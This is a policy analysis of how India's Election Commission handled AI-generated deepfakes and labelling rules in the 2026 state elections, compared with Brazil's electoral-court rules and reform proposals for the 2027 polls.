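On 3 April P. Shanmugam, the CPI(M)'s state secretary, asked Patnaik and the state government to act on an AI-generated video called "Kandan Murugan Vote", after a Hindu god popular in Tamil Nadu. DT Next's *CPM flags poll code violations, seeks action on AI video, IPS posting* (2026) reports that the party objected to the video's appeal to religious feeling. The Model Code forbids such appeals for votes whether or not AI is involved, so a label would not have satisfied the party. The three-hour duty would have applied only if the video was misleading or unlawful and had appeared on a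 party account.

The second complaint did not involve AI, but it tested how quickly officials could respond. PTI's *EC intervention sought in alleged online political campaign by TVK* (2026) reports that on 22 April, the day before the vote and within the silence period, two Chennai residents asked Patnaik to act against online campaigning by Vijay's party, TVK, and to have the material removed. A decision even a day later would have been useless. Neither complaint's outcome has been published, so there is no evidence showing whether Patnaik's office met the three-hour limit.

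The public record is just as thin in the other two large states. In Assam, a candidate of the regional party Asom Jatiya Parishad complained about a fabricated AI video of herself, according to Storyboard18. In West Bengal, official BJP accounts posted several of the communal AI videos in late March and April, when the Code was in force. There is no public sign that officials acted against them.

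The Commission also does not appear to have punished any party in the five elections for leaving out an AI label. It may have sent private letters, and its total of 11,000 could include a few unlabelled party videos. But its sanctions, such as a censure or a ban on campaigning, depend on publicity for much of their effect, because parties that never hear of anyone being punished have little reason to change their habits.

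Officials could easily have found some of the breaches themselves. The Quint published its audit only on 8 May, after the count, but its unlabelled examples included posts on official party accounts, which a monitoring committee could have checked every morning. Instead, the most prominent AI case of the campaign was against an account with no known party connection, and the police opened it within half a day.

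### The dispute over even-handedness

DAHRD's charge that 119 breaches of the Model Code in Assam went unpunished is serious but hard to assess. The group itself decided what counted as a breach, and many of the accounts it monitored did not belong to parties or candidates, whom the Code binds. It is also not clear how many of the 119 breaches officials knew about, and their inaction is weaker evidence of favouritism if nobody had reported the post to them.

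Other critics had accused the Commission of favouring the BJP long before the spring campaigns. Waghre lists several grievances, including hurried revisions of the electoral rolls that critics fear will disenfranchise millions of voters. In December 2024, a High Court ordered the Commission to release polling-station camera footage, and within days the government changed the rules so that the Commission could refuse. The Commission later directed officials to destroy such footage 45 days after an election. The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital-rights group, complained in June 2024 that the Commission had stayed silent while campaigners repeatedly targeted religious minorities.

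Most of this concerns electoral rolls and records, not online posts, and some of Waghre's evidence supports the opposite conclusion. During the 2024 campaign, the Commission reportedly wrote to the presidents of both the BJP and Congress about breaches of the Model Code of Conduct.

The difference in how two AI cases were handled is more damaging. The BJP's Maharashtra clips of November 2024 were still on its official account 14 months later. In March 2026 the Kerala police, on the Commission's instructions, demanded that a video mocking Modi and the Commission's head be removed within hours. A major party's official account should surely have received more scrutiny than an individual user.

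Either partisanship or a wish to protect the Commission's reputation would explain the difference. The Kerala video attacked the Commission directly, while the Maharashtra clips attacked only politicians. The Kerala notices fit the second explanation fairly well, since the police targeted hundreds of posts about the Commission's own clerical error. Using election powers to protect the Commission's reputation would still be a misuse, though a different one from helping the BJP. The rules had also become stricter between the two cases, and different officials were involved.

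The Commission does not appear to have answered the Assam study, and it has defended its neutrality in general terms. During the row over the seal, it said it had a "rigorous and foolproof system" to keep elections free from outside influence. Kelkar told reporters that suspending an official and ordering an inquiry showed a commitment to transparency, according to South First. The inquiry was complete by 27 March, but officials would not explain exactly how the seal had got through. The Kerala police promised "prompt, lawful, and impartial action" against anyone who tried to disrupt the election.

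Better records could settle much of the argument. In April 2024, X withheld political posts that the Commission had ordered it to take down and called on the Commission to publish all its takedown orders, according to Reuters' *Social media platform X withholds some political posts in India*. A useful list for 2026 would give, for each of the 11,000 items, the account, the legal ground, the times of the complaint and the notice, what officials did, whether the item was synthetic and whether it had a label. This list would show only whom officials had acted against, so researchers would also need the complaints that officials rejected or never answered.

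Enforcement could be unfair even if officials acted on the same number of posts from each party. If one party broke the rules 500 times and another 100 times, and officials acted on 50 posts from each, they would have dealt with a tenth of the first party's breaches and half of the second's. To test for fairness, someone independent would have to collect every post from a fixed set of official accounts, as Bellingcat did for December 2025, decide which ones broke the rules, and only then look up what officials had done about them. Missing labels would be fairly easy to identify, because checking whether a video has a label covering a tenth of the screen requires no political judgment.

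## Plans and proposals for the 2027 state elections

After the spring elections, the Commission's public work on AI was mainly training for its press officers. The Election Commission of India's *ECI holds One-day conference for Media and Communication Officers* (2026), a press note of 12 June, describes a conference for more than 350 officers from all 36 states and union territories. They practised drafting press notes and "tackling misinformation and narratives", and colleagues from the states that had just voted shared their experience. The note does not mention AI, deepfakes or labels.

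AI did come up at a second conference on 3 July, which more than 260 officers attended. Vivek Joshi, one of the two election commissioners alongside Gyanesh Kumar, warned that "motivated actors" were spreading deepfakes and other misleading or "even mischievous" content to erode trust in institutions, according to ANI's *CEC Gyanesh Kumar Urges ECI to Prevent Misinformation* (2026). Joshi repeated the warning on 8 July to about 200 officials from ten states and territories, according to Prokerala's *Every action of ECI is based on the Constitution and electoral laws* (2026).

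Joshi described a danger to institutions rather than candidates. The fakes of Gaurav Gogoi in Assam would hardly fit that description because they attacked a politician, and the word "mischievous" could cover a lot of satire. Police in Kerala had recently pursued hundreds of posts about the Commission's own clerical error, so officers could easily conclude from such a speech that their first job was to defend the Commission.

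The Commission also hosted an international forum in July at which Brazil's electoral court discussed AI and deepfakes, according to the court (TSE, 2026). In November it wrote to five of the states that vote next, but the letter dealt with retired officials whom state governments had re-employed, according to Prokerala's *ECI tightens political neutrality rules for retired officials* (2026). As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have issued a new instruction on AI, reviewed how parties followed the existing ones, or added to the single enforcement total it gave in April. The October 2025 advisory therefore still applies, and its gaps remain.

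### The seven elections and the October warning

Goa, Manipur, Punjab, Uttar Pradesh and Uttarakhand vote early in 2027, and Gujarat and Himachal Pradesh later in the year. If voting starts in February and the campaigns last as long as those of spring 2026, the Commission will have to announce the first election dates around January. Parliament would then have almost no time to change the law before the first five states vote, although the Commission can amend its own advisory in a day. The Delhi High Court's next hearing on automated blocking, on 18 January, may well fall mid-campaign.

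On 21 October, Nanjappa (2026) reported in *Deepfake threat looms over 2027 assembly polls; agencies flag UP, Punjab, Manipur* that intelligence officials expected "anti-national elements" in India and abroad to spread AI videos of leading politicians. The officials were watching Punjab, Uttar Pradesh and Manipur most closely. One said that such groups normally push five to ten videos a day but would try to produce at least 100 to 150 as the elections approached, to overwhelm fact-checkers so that some fakes went unanswered. Officials thought the danger was greatest in rural areas, where people would receive the videos through WhatsApp.

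The officials are unnamed and gave no evidence for the daily figures. Nanjappa also reports, without naming the study, that 75 per cent of voters were exposed to synthetic media during the 2024 general election. That could be true even though researchers found AI in only about 1 per cent of viral WhatsApp messages, since a voter who sees hundreds of messages counts as exposed after seeing one fake. But the share of voters exposed is a poor measure of how much deception there was.

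The plan the officials describe is plausible, because AI has made videos very cheap to produce. Most of the Commission's rules would not stop it, since anonymous forgers don't label their work and the parties' three-hour takedown duty does not apply to them. One official linked the threat to protests against the revision of the electoral rolls, which is a reason for some caution. Opponents of the revision have a right to campaign against it, with or without AI, and police could use a term as loose as "anti-national" against them.

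### Brazil's ban on deepfakes

Brazil is the closest comparison because its electoral authority, the Superior Electoral Court (TSE), also wrote its own rules on AI. The TSE both runs elections and judges disputes about them. Its *Resolução nº 23.732, de 27 de fevereiro de 2024* (2024) cites the electoral code and the elections law as the source of the court's power, whereas India's Commission relies on the general wording of Article 324. The TSE amended the rules in March 2026 after a public consultation and hearings. *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet* (Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by three Brazilian civil-society groups, sets out the changes.

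| | India's advisory | Text of Brazil's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Label on a video | Covers 10 per cent of the screen | Watermark, audio description and opening notice, naming the technology |
| Deepfake made with the person's consent | Allowed with a label | Banned if it helps or harms a candidacy |
| Missing label | No stated penalty | Immediate removal and possible further action |
| New AI content showing candidates just before the vote | Allowed with a label | Banned from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after |
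| Public record of removals | None | Database of the court's rulings on false claims about the election |

The TSE's 2024 resolution defines a deepfake as any audio or video clip that uses digital tools to create or change the likeness or voice of a living, dead or fictional person. A candidate who uses one to help or harm a candidacy can lose their registration or, if elected, their seat. Read literally, the rule would ban the avatars of Karunanidhi and Jayalalithaa, the video of Modi's dead mother and the greetings in candidates' own cloned voices, whether or not anyone was deceived. It would not cover still images, although a separate clause forbids fabricated content that spreads plainly false facts and could harm the fairness of the election.

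Brazil's labelling rule is better drafted than India's in two respects. It requires a spoken notice as well as a visible label on real video with a synthetic voice, so people who only listen are warned too. It also exempts logos, improvements to picture or sound quality, and the customary montages that put candidates and supporters in one photograph. The montage exemption is too broad, since a montage can show a meeting that never took place.

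The TSE's 2026 amendments allow a judge to reverse the burden of proof where a complainant would find it excessively hard to prove that content was manipulated. The person responsible must then show how and at what stages they used AI, and that the information is true. This rule would have been useful against the BJP's Maharashtra clips of November 2024, because the party would have had to explain where its "leaked" recordings came from. But Boselli and colleagues warn that campaigns could also use it against authentic material. Someone who receives a genuine recording from a whistleblower may be unable to prove how it was made.

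### How the Brazilian rules fared in 2026

Boselli and colleagues had pointed out in March that Brazilian courts disagreed on what a deepfake was. Some followed the literal text, while others also required the content to be hyper-realistic and look authentic. The TSE left the definition unchanged, and the disagreement reached it in the middle of the campaign for the 4 October general election.

The test case in Brazil was an AI video in which Jair Bolsonaro, a former president, backed his son. The question was whether the ban on deepfakes applied even without deceit (Santos, *Brazil's Top Electoral Court Weighs a Bolsonaro Deepfake*, 2026). According to *Brazil is defining what a deepfake is, five weeks before it votes* (Stanciuc, 2026), an AI avatar had allowed Bolsonaro to campaign despite a ban on his communications. The decision could affect more than 50 other cases, including some about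 videos of invented endorsements and opinion polls that never took place (Jornal de Brasília, *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações*, 2026).

Ribeiro (2026), in *Brazil's electoral court defines deepfakes. And lets one go*, reports that by 4 September the court had settled on a definition and ruled that the most discussed deepfake of the campaign, presumably the Bolsonaro video, fell outside it. The ban's literal text forbids a synthetic video of a living politician supporting a candidate, so the court must have read it more narrowly. That was probably the better result for free speech, but candidates had spent the first weeks of the campaign not knowing what could lose them their seats.

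The ban did not keep deepfakes out of the campaign. Researchers from one project, Vigia, identified 554 in 40 days, according to Meio News' *Deepfakes circulam nas redes durante campanha eleitoral mesmo com proibição* (2026). That is about 14 a day, roughly a tenth of what the Indian official predicted, although the project will not have found them all. Of 920 items that Vigia analysed, 371 (40 per cent) carried a notice that AI had produced or altered them, compared with the 5 per cent that Bellingcat found on four Indian party accounts in December 2025. The two samples are too different to show that penalties explain the gap, but Brazil's figure suggests that widespread labelling is possible.

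Correio do Povo's *Decisões sobre deepfakes na Justiça Eleitoral crescem 356% em 2026* (2026) reports that Brazil's electoral courts have issued 403 decisions on deepfakes since 2020, with a rise of 356 per cent in 2026. The rise is less striking if it is measured against 2025, when Brazil held neither general nor municipal elections. By contrast, India's Commission has not published any decisions about a missing label. Meio News published its figures two days before the vote, so they cannot show whether campaigns obeyed the ban on new AI content in the final 72 hours.

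### A binding rule with graded penalties

Tushar Panchal, the founder and chief executive of the political consultancy WarRoom Strategies, has proposed five reforms for India. The firm advises parties, and Panchal discloses that it produced synthetic or AI-assisted material in the 2024 or 2026 election cycle. Panchal therefore has a business interest in the reforms, some of which would regulate this work. That interest doesn't necessarily bias Panchal against strict rules, since a large consultancy can handle paperwork that would burden a small rival.

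The first reform would turn the advisories, which bind parties but carry no set penalties, into a permanent instrument. It would keep the 10 per cent label, ban synthetic depictions that voters could mistake for authentic ones, and set penalties that start with censure and rise with the seriousness of the offence. Fabrications that defame a candidate could be treated as a corrupt practice under section 123 of the 1951 Act. Panchal would accept either new rules under the Conduct of Elections Rules, 1961, drafted with the law ministry, or a standing order under Article 324.

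The standing order would be quicker but would solve little, because it would rest on the same power as the advisories. Fines would probably need legislation. The statutory penalty for an unsigned poster could be a model, though its prison term would be far too harsh for a missing label. A modest fine for each unlabelled post on an official account would be far easier to use than withdrawing a party's recognition.

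The most serious objection to a ban on misleading AI content is that it could restrict free speech. Article 19(1)(a) of the Constitution protects political expression, and a vague ban would let officials punish jokes they disliked. Panchal would exempt satire and openly labelled material, but someone would still have to decide what counts as satire, and critics already doubt the Commission's neutrality. Brazil's experience suggests settling the definition well before a campaign and keeping the heaviest penalties for deliberate deception. Imposing a fine for a missing label requires much less judgment than enforcing a ban on misleading content.

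In spring 2026 such a fine would have given the BJP, Congress and the DMK a reason to label the manifesto videos that The Quint found. Nodal officers had no ground for acting against unlabelled but otherwise lawful posts, and Brazil's rule of immediate removal would have given them one. Neither measure would have affected Politooons, the anonymous account that drew most of the views of AI-generated content in the Assam study, unless investigators had tied it to a party.

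The European Union avoids part of this problem by requiring anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake to label it, whatever the time of year. The AI Act of 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for this rule. A few days earlier, Hindustan Times' *Deepfakes to be labelled as per new EU policy on artificial intelligence* (2026) described it as new law. A similar rule in India would have covered the January videos of Gogoi, which the BJP's Assam unit posted before any election had been called.

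### A permanent technical unit

Panchal also wants the Commission to employ its own specialists between elections. They would examine suspect recordings, advise the state monitoring committees and keep an archive of approved campaign material that people could check circulating clips against. The Commission now depends largely on complaints, platforms and outside fact-checkers.

An official laboratory risks making the Commission the arbiter of truth for election videos. Detection tools make mistakes, and a wrong finding from the Commission would do more damage than a wrong label from a platform. If the laboratory declared a politician's real confession synthetic, few voters would hear the correction before polling day. Publishing its methods, as Panchal suggests, would help experts but would not help a candidate two days before the vote.

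Brazil's electoral courts may sign agreements with universities to supply forensic experts, and parties may still hire others. In August the court also created an advisory council with specialists from ten fields, according to the TSE (2026). India could make similar agreements with universities before February. Findings from two independent laboratories would be more convincing than a single finding from the Commission.

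In Assam, such experts might have examined the passport images that Congress displayed and Himanta Biswa Sarma called AI fakes. They might also have told police in Kerala whether viewers could mistake the video of Modi and Kumar for a recording, although an ordinary viewer could have judged that too. The unit would have made little difference to labelling, because a clerk with a list of official accounts can see when a video has no label.

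### Approval before publication

The most intrusive proposal would require a party or candidate to have AI material certified before using it. The committee's approval number would go into the file's metadata. This is prior restraint, which lets officials stop speech before anyone hears it. Courts usually examine it more strictly than punishment afterwards. Waiting for approval would hurt a party in government less than an opponent who needs to answer an accusation the same evening.

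Panchal recognises the problem and would apply the rule only to paid or amplified material, with a strict deadline and a fast appeal. Without these limits, Panchal would prefer disclosure alone. But paid online advertisements already need certificates, so the limited version would mainly add the approval number and a check for AI. It could also clarify the status of a free post that a party later pays to promote. These changes would be useful, but much smaller than "pre-certification of AI content" suggests.

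The broader version, covering every post, would be unworkable. Bellingcat counted 98 apparently synthetic posts from four party units in one month, before the campaign had begun. During an election, committees would have to review thousands of clips from parties and candidates, and each decision could be appealed. In 2024 the Delhi High Court considered it impractical to certify political posts on social media.

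If committees had reviewed all official posts in spring 2026, they might have stopped some of the communal videos in West Bengal, but they would also have delayed harmless manifesto clips by up to 48 hours. The approval number would not have helped most people on WhatsApp, where metadata is easily lost. Voters might also have read the certificate as the Commission's endorsement of the content.

### A silence period for online posts

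A committee under Umesh Sinha, then a senior deputy election commissioner, recommended on 10 January 2019 extending the silence period from television to print and online media. Parliament has not acted on this. Panchal now proposes banning the publication or promotion of new political content online in the final 48 hours.

This goes much further than Brazil's rule, which applies in the final 72 hours only to new synthetic material that uses the image, voice or words of a candidate or public figure. Boselli and colleagues presume that the court had in mind a 2025 case from Buenos Aires. Hours before a legislative election, an AI video showed former president Mauricio Macri falsely announcing that a candidate of his own party had withdrawn. It then urged people to vote for her opponent. A label would not have helped, because the makers wanted voters to believe the video.

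The strongest objection to Panchal's version is that forgers would ignore it while honest campaigns obeyed it. If an anonymous account posted a fake bribery video at 11 pm, a party that published a new denial would break the rule, unless the law made an exception for replies. A ban on all new political content could also stop ordinary voters from arguing online. Under Brazil's narrower ban, a candidate can still reply with a real video, and campaigns only have to go without AI imagery for a few days.

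A rule like Brazil's would have clearly covered the Maharashtra clips if they were synthetic, as fact-checkers concluded. It would have done less in spring 2026, when the late complaint about TVK's online campaign in Chennai did not concern AI. Only the wider ban could have settled that complaint, and even then officials would have had less than a day to act. The Commission could issue an advisory in January asking parties to observe the narrower ban, but Parliament would need to legislate to bind everyone else.

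### An audit after each election

Panchal's last proposal is a public report after every election on complaints, removals, platforms' response times and the share of AI posts that carried labels. The report would use a sample from official party and candidate accounts and a method published in advance. Two people would classify the same posts to check that they agreed. Bellingcat did something similar for four party units, but without the Commission's access to complaints and takedown notices.

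The audit needs no new power and restricts nobody's speech. But the Commission would be auditing itself, and could choose a sample or a definition of "resolved" that made it look good. University researchers should draw the sample and do the coding, and the Commission should release the records they need. Publishing a list of removed posts might also spread the falsehoods again. Brazil's database deals with this by keeping the file itself confidential while showing the public the court's decision, a description of the post, its audience figures and the removal date. It also includes decisions in which the court refused to remove content.

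An audit after the vote could not have changed the spring campaigns. But if the Commission had published one by the summer, parties in Uttar Pradesh and Punjab would know whether officials had noticed the missing labels, and the officers at the July conferences could have studied actual cases. The Commission presumably still has the notices and complaints from spring 2026 and could publish them before the first campaigns of 2027. It could then audit the first five elections of 2027 in time for Gujarat and Himachal Pradesh.
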